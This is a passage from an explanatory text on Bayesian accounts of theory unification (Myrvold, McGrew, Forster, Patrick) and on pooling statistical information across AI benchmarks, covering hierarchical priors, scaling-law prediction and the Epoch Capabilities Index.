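The lupus case may suggest that hypotheses about common causes never unify anything in Myrvold's sense. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined a common cause partly as one whose effects are independent of each other once we know whether the cause is present. Myrvold solves this problem by distinguishing a cause in one case from the hypothesis that such causes operate across many cases.

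Imagine a hospital that records two symptoms in 100 patients. According to one hypothesis, half the patients have an undetected infection, and each symptom appears independently in 90% of the infected and 10% of the rest. Each symptom should then appear in half of the patients. Both should appear together in 41%, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. Myrvold gives the general formula for the excess:

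Pr(A, B) − Pr(A) × Pr(B) = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

Here p is the probability of the cause, a₁ and a₀ are the probabilities of symptom A with and without it, and b₁ and b₀ are the same probabilities for symptom B. In this case the excess is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16.

If the hypothesis is true, the record of one symptom carries on average about 32 bits of information about the record of the other. Given a list of the infected patients, it would carry no further information. The hypothesis of such an infection therefore unifies the two records, although diagnosing it in one patient does not unify that patient's symptoms. As with a shared slope, one finding provides information about the other only while something that affects both is unknown.

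### McGrew and Schupbach

Timothy McGrew published a similar account in 2003, independently of Myrvold. One of his examples concerns two images of quasars, extremely bright and distant objects, that astronomers found in 1979 to have the same spectrum. There might have been two quasars, or one quasar whose light had been bent by a massive object on its way to Earth. Suppose 1,000 spectra were equally likely. Each hypothesis gives any particular spectrum for one image a probability of 1/1,000. But the one-quasar hypothesis gives the matching pair a probability of 1/1,000, and the two-quasar hypothesis gives it one in a million. Blanchard notes that the one-quasar hypothesis doesn't really explain either spectrum, only why they match. (Later observations revealed a cluster of galaxies that was bending the light.)

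McGrew compares two hypotheses directly and calls h₁ more consilient than h₂ if the findings are more relevant to each other given h₁. Myrvold scores each hypothesis separately, but the difference between two scores is the quantity that McGrew uses:

U(e₁, e₂; h₁) − U(e₁, e₂; h₂) = I(e₁, e₂ | h₁) − I(e₁, e₂ | h₂)

Schupbach (2005), in *On a Bayesian Analysis of the Virtue of Unification*, proved that the two accounts require the same underlying inequality. Schupbach also examined five supposed counterexamples and concluded that they help separate unification from other concepts. According to Castellani and colleagues, both Schupbach and Myrvold reply to Lange that his cases look damaging only if one already assumes that unification must get its value from explanation.

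The choice of comparison can still matter. Myrvold constructs a case in which two findings are independent for someone undecided about h, but have a relevance to each other of 0.19 bits if h is true and 0.31 bits if it is false. By his first measure, h unifies the findings, but its negation unifies them more. This can happen only when one finding alone favors h and the other counts against it.

### Forster and predictive accuracy

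Forster, in *Discussion*, agrees that Myrvold has captured an important feature of unified theories, but thinks the virtue of that feature is better understood as predictive accuracy than as Bayesian confirmation. Evidence confirms a hypothesis by making it more likely to be true, but even a false hypothesis can make predictions that are close to correct.

Two metal rods are 100.0 and 100.4 millimeters long, and someone who does not know their lengths measures them with an instrument whose standard error is 1 millimeter. One model gives each rod its own length. The other wrongly gives both the same length, estimated by averaging all the measurements. This average is biased by 0.2 millimeters for each rod, but it has half the variance of the separate estimates because it uses twice as much data.

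| Measurements per rod | Expected squared error, separate lengths | Expected squared error, one shared length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 13 | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

The false model gives better estimates until there are 13 measurements of each rod. In 1994 Forster and Elliott Sober proposed choosing between such models with the Akaike Information Criterion, which takes the logarithm of the likelihood at the best fit and subtracts one point for each adjustable parameter. If ten measurements per rod give averages that differ by 0.4 millimeters, separate lengths improve the fit by 0.4 points but lose one point for the extra parameter, so the shared length scores higher. With 100 measurements per rod and the same difference, the fit improves by 4 points, so separate lengths score higher.

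In *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, Myrvold and Harper (2002) accept that this method is useful but argue that it cannot be the whole of scientific inference. It estimates how accurately a fitted model would predict the results of repeating the same experiment. In one of their examples, 100 noisy data points lie around the bell-shaped curve 10e^(−x²), with x between −1 and 1. A constant and four sine and cosine terms fit them well. But these waves repeat every 2 units, so at x = 2 the fitted curve is back near 10, while the true curve has fallen to 0.2. The criterion cannot penalize this error because repeating the experiment would never produce a data point at x = 2.

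They argue that extrapolation needs measurements that agree on a quantity with a causal role. For example, the orbits of six planets give estimates of the Sun's pull at seven times the Earth's distance, where none of the six orbits, and these estimates agree to within 1%. The coefficients of an arbitrary curve have no causal role, however well the curve fits.

The rod example shows why accuracy should be distinguished from confirmation. With ten measurements per rod, someone who knew that the lengths differed slightly could still sensibly use the shared estimate. Its accuracy would not be evidence that the rods were equally long.

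### Patrick's equivalence objection

In *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue*, Patrick (2018) applies a condition from the philosopher Carl Hempel. If unity makes a theory more credible, logically equivalent theories must unify the same evidence equally well, and a theory must unify logically equivalent bodies of evidence to the same degree. Patrick argues that the leading Bayesian accounts cannot meet these requirements.

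The coin records illustrate the problem. If we list the evidence as the first record and the second record, each has a relevance of 10 bits to the other under "copied". We can also list it as the first record and the statement that the two records match, which contains exactly the same information. Whatever the first record contains, a match is certain under "copied" and has a probability of 1/1,024 with two separate coins, so the two items are irrelevant to each other under both hypotheses. For someone choosing between these hypotheses, U is now zero, and the match alone favors "copied" by 1,024 to 1.

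Myrvold's definition allows for this, since he applies U to a list of findings and warns that merging them into one statement changes the result. Rewording the theory is less of a problem for him, because equivalent theories assign the same probabilities and so get the same U. Patrick proposes basing unity on relations in the world, such as causation, which do not depend on how anyone words the theory or the evidence.

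This is a good objection to treating U as a fixed property of a theory and its evidence. It does not affect the total support for "copied", which is the same for both lists. Only the share we attribute to unification changes.

### Surprise at finding a unified theory

Castellani and colleagues accept Myrvold's result for evidence within a theory's intended domain, meaning observations that the theory could predict or rule out. They argue that the fact that scientists found a unified theory at all is also relevant evidence, although it lies outside that domain. Many sets of phenomena seem to allow no such theory, so finding one can be surprising.

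Call a theory viable if it agrees with all the data that anyone could collect in its domain. Let t be the prior probability that the viable theory is unified. Let q be the probability that some unified theory would fit the data known so far even if the viable theory is not unified. Once scientists have found a unified theory that fits, the probability that the viable theory is unified becomes

t / (t + (1 − t) × q)

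In the paper's numerical example, t is 2/11, or 18%. If q is 1, finding a unified theory is no surprise, so the probability stays at 18%. If q is 1/10, it rises to 69%. A small allowance for the chance that scientists found the wrong unified theory leaves their theory with a probability of 66%.

Physicists can estimate q for grand unified theories, which treat three of the forces between particles as parts of a single force. Only about 3% of the sets of particles that might have existed would fit such a theory, and the known particles do. A physicist who initially gave grand unification a probability of 3% should therefore raise it to 49%. Conspiracy theories also connect many apparently unrelated facts, but they are so flexible that their proponents can nearly always find a connection. Their q is therefore close to 1, and the unity of the story adds almost nothing to its credibility.

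The argument depends on some prior preference for unified theories. Castellani and colleagues prove that the effect vanishes if t only reflects the unified share of all the theories that fit the data. Outside cases like particle physics, q is also hard to estimate because it concerns theories nobody has written down. An ideal reasoner would know from the data alone whether a unified theory could fit them, so finding one would be no surprise. Castellani and colleagues acknowledge that they have to drop this assumption of omniscience, so their argument suits real scientists better than the ideal agent in Myrvold's proof.

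Everyone in the dispute can accept the identity linking U to support, because it follows from the rules of probability, but they disagree about what U measures. Myrvold considers it the part of unification that counts as evidence, and tells readers who dislike the word to choose another. Lange thinks it measures only relevance, which a coincidence can provide as well as a real explanation can.

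## What sharing a slope does to a forecast

In the example with eight possible slopes, each study found its slope exactly, but real slope estimates have error bars. How a model links benchmarks can change both a forecast and its stated uncertainty.

In an invented example, benchmark A has a long series of scores, and its log-odds rise by 1.0 for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.1. Benchmark B is newer, and its few scores give a slope of 1.6, with a standard error of 0.4. The best model now scores 12% on B, or −2 in log-odds, which we treat as exact. A model trained with 100 times as much compute is two tenfold steps ahead, so if B's slope is b, the forecast for its log-odds on B is −2 + 2b.

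### How data on one benchmark reach another

Let a be the slope on A. If the slopes are separate and have independent priors, the posterior splits into one factor per benchmark, so the scores on A have no effect on the forecast for B. If the benchmarks have a common slope a, both sets of scores help to estimate it:

P(a | all scores) ∝ P(a) × P(A's scores | a) × P(B's scores | a)

The scores on A now affect the forecast for B, but only through the factor P(A's scores | a), which measures how well each possible slope fits them. In the example, this factor is a bell curve centered on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Twenty scores on A would have the same effect on the forecast for B as 2,000 if they produced the same bell curve.

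Partial pooling gives each benchmark its own slope but draws both slopes from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the between-benchmark spread:

P(a, b, μ | all scores) ∝ P(μ) × P(a | μ) × P(b | μ) × P(A's scores | a) × P(B's scores | b)

The scores on A are evidence about a, which is evidence about μ, which is evidence about b. The course chapter *Hierarchical models* explains that if μ and τ were fixed in advance, the scores on A would no longer be evidence about b.

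### Three forecasts from the same scores

Without pooling, the slope for B is 1.6, with a standard error of 0.4. Over two tenfold steps, the forecast log-odds are −2 + 2 × 1.6 = 1.2, or a score of 77%. The standard error doubles to 0.8, which gives a 95% interval from 41% to 94%.

Full pooling averages the two slopes, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The precision is 100 for A and 6.25 for B, so the common slope is

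(100 × 1.0 + 6.25 × 1.6) / 106.25 = 1.04

The precisions add up, so the standard error is 1/√106.25, or 0.097. The forecast is 52%, with an interval from 42% to 61%.

The partial pooling example uses τ = 0.3 and a flat prior on μ. *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation* (Röver and Friede, 2018) gives a shortcut for exactly two sources. The difference between two draws from the same bell curve has variance 2τ², so A's estimate can serve as a prior for b with that much extra variance. This prior has mean 1.0 and variance 0.1² + 2 × 0.3² = 0.19. Its precision is 5.3, a little less than the 6.25 of B's own data. The resulting slope is 1.33, and the forecast is 66%, with an interval from 38% to 86%.

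Other values of τ fill in the range between full pooling and no pooling:

| Between-benchmark spread τ | Weight on A | Slope for B | Forecast for B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pooling) | 94% | 1.04 | 52% | 42–61% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 1.09 | 55% | 39–69% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 1.33 | 66% | 38–86% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 1.49 | 73% | 39–92% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 1.56 | 75% | 40–93% |
| No limit (no pooling) | 0% | 1.60 | 77% | 41–94% |

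Every row uses the same scores. The interval in the top row is narrow because the forecaster set τ to zero, which assumes a common slope. This assumption hardly moves the lower end of the interval, but it lowers the upper end from 94% to 61%. The forecaster is therefore claiming that scores on B won't be very high at 100 times the compute.

The value of further data also depends on τ. If we knew that A's slope was exactly 1.0, full pooling would give a forecast of 50% for B with no uncertainty. With τ = 0.3, knowing A's slope exactly would reduce the standard error of B's slope only from 0.295 to 0.291. Halving the standard error of B's own estimate would reduce the standard error of B's slope to 0.18, so the forecaster should spend any remaining budget on data for B.

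### Why two benchmarks cannot settle the spread

The two measured slopes differ by 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. If the slopes were equal, sampling error would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. A τ of about 0.31 fits the measurements best, but it makes them only 1.2 times as probable as a τ of zero does. A τ of 0.6 makes them about as probable as zero does.

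The prior on τ therefore determines the forecast. A common choice is a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero, with a scale that sets its width. The central forecast for B is about 54% with a scale of 0.1, 65% with a scale of 0.5, and 69% with a scale of 1.0. With a scale of 0.5, the data from the two slopes only shift the median of τ from 0.34 to 0.32.

Röver and Friede found a similar result with real data in their main application. A trial of a drug for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare brain disorder, had stopped early with only 12 patients. When they combined it with an observational study of 88 patients, the median of τ moved from 0.34 to 0.28, and they commented that two studies provide very little information about the spread. The combination still narrowed the trial's interval by a third, as much as if the trial had enrolled about 27 patients. That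 gain depended on a prior that made large differences between the studies unlikely.

With two groups, a forecaster can't avoid the choice by using a prior that favors no value of τ, as Gelman (2006) shows in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*. A flat prior on τ leads to no pooling, because the probability of the data declines too slowly as τ increases to rule out arbitrarily large values. A flat prior on the logarithm of τ leads to full pooling, because it puts unlimited weight near zero and data can never exclude a spread of zero. In the example, one of these seemingly neutral priors would forecast 77% and the other 52%.

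For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends priors that are roughly flat near zero and decline gently for large values. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) gives similar advice for combining medical studies, and warns that the prior may largely determine the result when there are few studies. It suggests that overestimating τ is often less harmful than underestimating it, since a higher τ moves the analysis towards treating the studies separately.

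Another approach is to estimate τ from the data and then treat the estimate as known. *Hierarchical models* notes that this understates the uncertainty, and with two benchmarks it can also lead to full pooling without the analyst noticing. In the example, the best-fitting τ is exactly zero whenever the measured slopes differ by less than 0.41. This would happen about half the time even if the true τ were 0.3.

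Adding benchmarks reduces the uncertainty in τ, but slowly. Even if we could measure slopes without error, the 95% interval for τ would run from about half to six times the observed spread with three benchmarks, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

The choice of prior matters even with eight groups, as in Gelman's main example. Eight schools ran coaching programs for the SAT, an American college admissions test, and their estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors from 9 to 18. The school with the highest estimate has a standard error of 15 on its own. Full pooling gives every school a gain of 7.7 points, with a standard error of 4.1. With a flat prior on τ, the standard deviation of the true gains across schools, the data were consistent with values up to about 20 points. Two other priors that statisticians had used as neutral defaults concentrated the estimate of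 τ near zero.

Past measurements can help set the prior. In the leaderboard data of Hardy and colleagues, differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of the variance in slopes, or a spread of about half the average slope. In the invented example, that would suggest a τ of about 0.7 and a forecast close to the unpooled one. This is only a rough guide, because Hardy and colleagues measured how raw scores rise with model size rather than how log-odds rise with compute.

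### When the common slope is false

Suppose B's true slope is 1.6. The larger model will then score 77%, well above 61%, the top of the fully pooled interval. The common slope of 1.04 is too low by 0.56, almost six of its standard errors. More data on A would make this worse by pulling the estimate closer to 1.0 and shrinking its error bar.

As with the two metal rods, assuming a common value can give a better central estimate even when the assumption is false. The pooled slope has a smaller mean squared error than B's own estimate as long as the true slopes differ by less than √(0.1² + 0.4²), or 0.41. If B's true slope were 1.4, for example, the typical error would be 0.39 with full pooling and 0.40 without it. But the pooled model's standard error would be 0.10, about a quarter of that typical error. Full pooling is therefore easier to defend for making a single best guess than for estimating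 how high the score might go.

Partial pooling with a prior on τ can partly correct itself. As the gap between the measured slopes widens, larger values of τ become more probable, and A loses weight. Röver and Friede tested this protection in simulations. In one set, they estimated the effect in a study of 25 patients with help from a study of 400, using a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5. A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time:

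| True spread | Intervals containing the truth, prior scale 0.5 | Intervals containing the truth, prior scale 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| 1.0 | 84.0% | 92.5% |
| 2.0 | 79.0% | 90.5% |

The intervals were too narrow when the true spread was much larger than was likely under the prior. The wider prior protected better against this but shared less information between the two studies. When the studies had the same true effect, the wider prior narrowed the small study's interval by about a quarter on average, compared with well over a third for the narrower prior.

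The method also assumes that a difference between the sources is equally likely to be in either direction. This may be wrong for benchmarks. If developers have recently concentrated their training on coding, for instance, a forecaster has reason to expect a steeper slope there than in older data on general knowledge. A larger τ would widen the interval for coding, but the method would still pull its center towards the older slope.

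### What a shared slope cannot supply

So far, B's current score has been known. Now suppose that B has 41 problems and every model has solved none of them. We can write the log-odds on B as

log-odds = b × (log₁₀ compute − m)

The midpoint m is the compute at which a model scores 50% on benchmark B, and is one way to express B's difficulty. We may be able to estimate b, the steepness of the curve, from results on benchmark A, but those results contain no information about m. The scores of zero on B show only that current models are well below the midpoint.

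The next table uses the fully pooled slope of 1.04 and ignores its small error. Each row assumes a different true success rate for the best current model.

| True success rate now | Chance of solving 0 of 41 | Score at 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 5% | 37% |
| 1.8% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.25% | 90% | 1.9% |
| 0.03% | 99% | 0.3% |

A result of 0 out of 41 makes the top row unlikely but hardly distinguishes between the bottom two. It therefore gives a rough upper limit for the future score and almost no lower limit. Reaching 50% would probably take at least 300 times as much compute, but it could take 10 million times as much or more. More data on A would not change this.

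A forecaster could also pool the difficulties, treating each benchmark's m as a draw from a common bell curve. This would produce a date or a compute level for B, but the answer would come almost entirely from the difficulties of other benchmarks, which are a doubtful guide to a test designed to be harder than them. The forecaster needs some direct evidence about B, such as a few solved problems or the results of giving models hints.

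### Errors common to every benchmark

Pooling reduces errors that vary independently from one benchmark to another. It can't reduce an error that affects them all in the same way. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the general formula for a weighted average S of task scores Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

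Var(S) = Σ wⱼ² Var(Yⱼ) + 2 Σ wⱼ wₖ Cov(Yⱼ, Yₖ)

The second sum runs over all pairs of tasks. If the errors tend to have the same sign, their covariances are positive, and a calculation that assumes independence understates the variance. The same formula applies to slopes. Suppose each benchmark's slope has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.4, plus an error shared by all the benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 100 slopes then has a standard error of 0.20, but counting only the separate errors would give 0.04.

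Wrong compute figures can cause an error shared by every benchmark. Suppose a forecaster believes that a company's new model used 100 times as much compute as its old one, when it really used 1,000 times as much. If the log-odds rose by 3 on every benchmark, the true slope is 1.0 per tenfold increase in compute, but the forecaster will calculate 1.5. The calculated slopes are identical, so the estimate of τ will be close to zero and full pooling will seem justified. For a benchmark now at 12%, the forecast at 100 times the compute will be 73% instead of the 50% that the true slope gives.

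Related models cause a similar problem. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Adding benchmarks does not solve this if the same related models take all of them, because a quirk of one base model will appear in many models' scores on every benchmark.

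Averaging the scores causes a different error. If two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, but one needs 100 times as much compute as the other to reach 50%, their average score passes through 50% as though the slope were only 0.84. A smooth average curve can therefore have a slope that matches none of its benchmarks. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how AI systems learn from real-world environments, finds that progress on single tasks is often jagged and varies between tasks, while the average over many tasks is much smoother. Its mathematical derivation of a single S-shaped curve for the average requires the tasks to have sufficiently similar midpoints and speeds.

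### Pooling task scores with a beta-binomial model

In AI evaluation, researchers also use hierarchical models to combine scores on many tasks at one point in time. Longjohn and colleagues describe a beta-binomial model for this purpose. Each AI model has its own success rate on each task, and the number of correct answers varies around that rate like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The success rates for one AI model come from a common beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For given values of these parameters, the estimated success rate on a task is

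(correct answers + α) / (questions + α + β)

The parameters α and β act like counts of earlier successes and failures. If α + β is 4,000, the estimate for a task with 200 questions comes mostly from the shared distribution, while the estimate for a task with 20,000 questions comes mostly from that task's own results.

Longjohn and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simulation. Models A and B attempt three tasks, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both answer exactly half the questions correctly on the two large tasks. On the small one, A gets 100 right and B gets 115. B's true success rate on the small task is 52.5%, compared with 50% for A.

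They first use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. Its 95% interval for the difference in average score runs from 5.9 percentage points in B's favor to 1.0 in A's favor, so it doesn't establish which model is better. The hierarchical model's range is 0.3 to 2.1 points, all in B's favor, which they count as the correct conclusion.

This conclusion comes mainly from the priors, which give A about 2,000 successes in 4,000 earlier attempts and B about 2,100 in 4,000. If both models had answered the same number of questions correctly on every task, B's estimated lead would have been 1.2 points instead of 1.3, and the interval would still have excluded zero. The priors happened to favor the right model, but the simulation does not show that the conclusion came from pooling the scores.

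Pooling made little difference with much weaker priors and more data. Longjohn and colleagues applied a bootstrap and a hierarchical model to the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a set of 19 image tasks with between 711 and 73,728 test questions each. They simulated individual answers to match the published accuracies. The top model averaged 68.0% with either method, with an interval of 67.8% to 68.1% from the bootstrap and 67.7% to 68.2% from the hierarchical model. Each task had enough questions to estimate its success rate with little help from the other tasks.

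Partial pooling is more useful when some items have much less data than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies it to the questions within a benchmark, so that an evaluation can stop repeating questions whose outcome is already clear and focus on the uncertain ones. Some questions therefore get far fewer attempts than others. Estimating each question's difficulty separately would give unstable results for those with few attempts, while treating all questions as equally hard would ignore real differences.

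Researchers can also use the data to help choose between pooled and separate models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices with access to a language model to novices with access to the internet on five tasks. The study fitted one model with independent effects for each task and another with partial pooling, both allowing for differences in participants' skill. It selected the partially pooled model using leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts each result from all the others. This is good evidence that pooling helps with similar participants on the same tasks. Cross-validation is less reassuring for a forecast at 100 times the compute, which goes beyond the range of the data.

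### Sharing structure across learning curves

Pooling can also apply to whole curves. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025), Schram, Hiller and colleagues used it to reduce the compute needed to find a scaling law. They trained 30 small language models that varied in width and number of layers, and recorded each model's loss at 11 points during training. They then hid the curves of some models, usually the larger ones, and predicted those curves from the rest.

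The method uses Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole curves instead of to a few parameters. It treats all the learning curves as variations around a common average curve and estimates how strongly curves from models of different widths resemble one another. It can therefore predict the curve of a model outside its data from the curves of models with the same width or the same number of layers.

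Sharing this structure improved the predictions. Across three ways of choosing which curves to hide, the average error in loss was between 0.10 and 0.12, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 for a simpler hierarchical Gaussian process, which did not learn the correlations between widths. Neural networks that had to learn the patterns from these few curves had errors of about 3. The method also did better than simpler alternatives on learning curves for machine translation.

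Schram and colleagues then fitted a scaling law to the observed and predicted curves together. The slope is the exponent on compute, so a more negative slope means that loss falls faster as compute grows. Fitting all 30 real curves gave a slope of −0.056.

| Training cost, as a share of all 30 models | Predicted slope, with variation over ten runs |
|---|---|
| 21% | −0.043 ± 0.002 |
| 34% | −0.052 ± 0.005 |
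| 85% | −0.059 ± 0.006 |

The lowest-compute option varied least between runs but had the largest error, missing the true slope by 0.013, more than six times the variation between runs. All ten runs used the same observed curves, so their agreement shows that the fitting procedure is repeatable but doesn't rule out an error that those curves cause in every run. The low-compute scaling law and the full one both predict a loss of about 2.9 at 10¹⁹ operations, but at 10²³ operations the low-compute law predicts about 1.97 and the full one about 1.72.

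The choice of models to train also affected the scaling laws. Schram and colleagues started with the five models that had the fewest layers, then added curves one at a time. Choosing the curve whose predictions varied most between runs gave the most consistent scaling laws. Adding the largest models first was about as accurate but used more compute.

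## Placing separate benchmarks on one capability scale

A shared slope can link two benchmarks even if no AI model has been tested on both, but putting them on one capability scale requires models in common. The method of Ho and colleagues, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the same models' scores on each benchmark to estimate which is harder. An examiner could similarly use the results of students who sat more than one exam to compare students who sat different ones.

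### The equation and the fit

Ho and colleagues predict a score from the capability C of the AI model and the difficulty D and slope α of the benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a narrow range of capability.

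Benchmarks differ a lot in how quickly scores rise with capability, even at the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the current index, lists a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The equation comes from item response theory, which test designers use to predict how a student will answer a single question. Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores because results for individual questions are not available for many benchmarks.

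All the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are fitted together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on the squares of the parameters. This penalty, called regularization, keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where the data hardly constrain them. The fit takes a few seconds on a computer. Capabilities rise steadily with release date, even though the fit does not use dates.

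The unit of the scale is as arbitrary as its origin. Dividing every capability and difficulty by the same number, and multiplying every slope by that number, changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fix both the unit and the origin by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. Anchoring the scale on other benchmarks hardly changed the estimates.

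### Why benchmarks need models in common

One anchor is enough only if chains of shared models connect it to all the other benchmarks. Suppose models P and Q take a coding benchmark, while models R and S take a mathematics benchmark. P and R each score 27%, or −1 in log-odds, and Q and S each score 73%, or +1. If we anchor the coding benchmark at difficulty 0 and slope 1, P has a capability of −1 and Q has a capability of 1. But every row of this table fits the mathematics scores exactly:

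| Mathematics difficulty | Mathematics slope | Capability of R | Capability of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| −3 | 0.5 | −5 | −1 |

In the first row, S and Q are equally capable. In the second and third, even R is better than Q, and in the last, S is only as good as P. The gap between R and S ranges from 0.5 to 4. Testing more models would not help if each took only one benchmark.

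A program that penalizes large parameters will still return a single answer. The squares of the mathematics difficulty and the capabilities of R and S add up to 2 in the first row and at least 27 in the others, so the program will place the two benchmarks at about the same level, even though the scores don't support that placement. A forecaster could instead assume that capabilities rise by a fixed amount each year and use the release dates of R and S to position the mathematics group. Any growth rate calculated from the combined scale would then partly repeat that assumption.

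Now suppose that Q also takes the mathematics benchmark and scores 27%. R got the same score, so Q and R must have the same capability, which is 1. This fixes the position of the mathematics group but not its unit:

| Mathematics slope | Mathematics difficulty | Capability of S | Predicted mathematics score for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 12% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1% |

S is ahead of Q in every row, but the lead ranges from 1 to 4 units. In principle, testing P in mathematics as well would show which row is right. But the three rows predict about five, two and zero correct answers on a 41-problem test, so a little luck could move P from one row to another. Even with perfect measurements, two shared models are just enough to join the groups, and checking whether the groups belong on one scale takes a third.

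The 179 models that Ho and colleagues kept have an average of 7.4 benchmark scores, so each model links several benchmarks. Epoch AI ran five of the 38 benchmarks itself, with consistent settings and many of the same models. The other results came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models.

An old benchmark and a new one may have no models in common, so they have to be compared through intermediate benchmarks that do share models. These links are weakest in the early years. Ho and colleagues had only a handful of models from before 2023 and left them out of their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

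Anthropic has an internal version of the index. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes it as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

### How much of the scale the data can test

The fit has one parameter for each AI model and two for each benchmark, minus the two that the anchor fixes:

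179 + 2 × 38 − 2 = 253

There are 1,324 scores and 253 parameters, or more than five scores per parameter. If models had unrelated strengths on different benchmarks, no choice of 253 numbers would reproduce the scores well, so the fit is evidence for a single scale.

The fit is good overall. The predictions account for 86.4% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.864), and the typical error is about 10 percentage points. Some of this accuracy comes from differences in benchmark difficulty, which alone predict a good part of the variation. Ho and colleagues also calculate R² separately for each benchmark, which measures only how well the predictions capture differences between models on that benchmark. This R² averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

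Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868. The two shapes would probably rank models in much the same order, but they could space them differently.

Some benchmarks also have more surplus scores than others. Suppose only two models have taken a new benchmark. Their capabilities are 2.0 and 2.5, and they score 20% and 60%. A slope of about 3.6 and a difficulty of about 2.4 fit these scores exactly. If the second model had scored 30% instead, a slope of about 1.1 and a difficulty of about 3.3 would have fit exactly. Some slope and difficulty will always fit two scores as long as the better model scores higher, so two scores provide almost no evidence that the benchmark measures the same capability as the others.

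The third score is the first that can test a benchmark's fit to the scale. For a model with a capability of 2.65, a fit to the first pair of scores predicts 72%, while a fit to the second pair predicts about a third. The overall R² is a poor guide to whether a new benchmark belongs on the scale, because it depends almost entirely on benchmarks with many more scores.

Low scores make this worse. Most results on the newest and hardest benchmarks lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this has probably led them to overestimate how difficult these benchmarks are.

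### Where one number falls short

Some well-covered benchmarks fit badly too. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out locations from images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. (A separate analysis of Epoch AI's data found a second dimension with a similar pattern.)

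The choice of benchmarks also affects what the scale measures. Each score counts equally in the fit, whether it comes from a few dozen questions or from the roughly 16,000 in MMLU. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. Including many mathematics tests will therefore make the scale lean towards mathematics, and they suspect their own set leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

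Refitting the scale 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks gave a median rate of progress of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the estimates between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But the full set leans towards mathematics, and random subsets of it usually will too, so this check can't show what the rate would be for a different mix of tasks.

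Developers could also inflate their models' estimated capabilities by training for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing recent benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with ones they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks quite often produced differences that large, so the result is compatible with no effect.

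### Placing people on the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as though they were AI models. With all the benchmarks included, average people came out as more capable than experts in the fields being tested.

The reason was that the groups had taken different tests. Most scores for average people came from common-sense benchmarks, which are easy for people but have historically been hard for AI. Difficulty on the scale is based on AI models' results, so doing well on these benchmarks raised average people's ratings a lot. Skilled people working outside their own field had mostly taken hard scientific tests. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, they scored 22%, slightly below what guessing would be expected to produce.

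The lab then removed eight benchmarks, keeping those that people and AI models find hard in roughly the same order. This produced a more plausible ranking:

| Group | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

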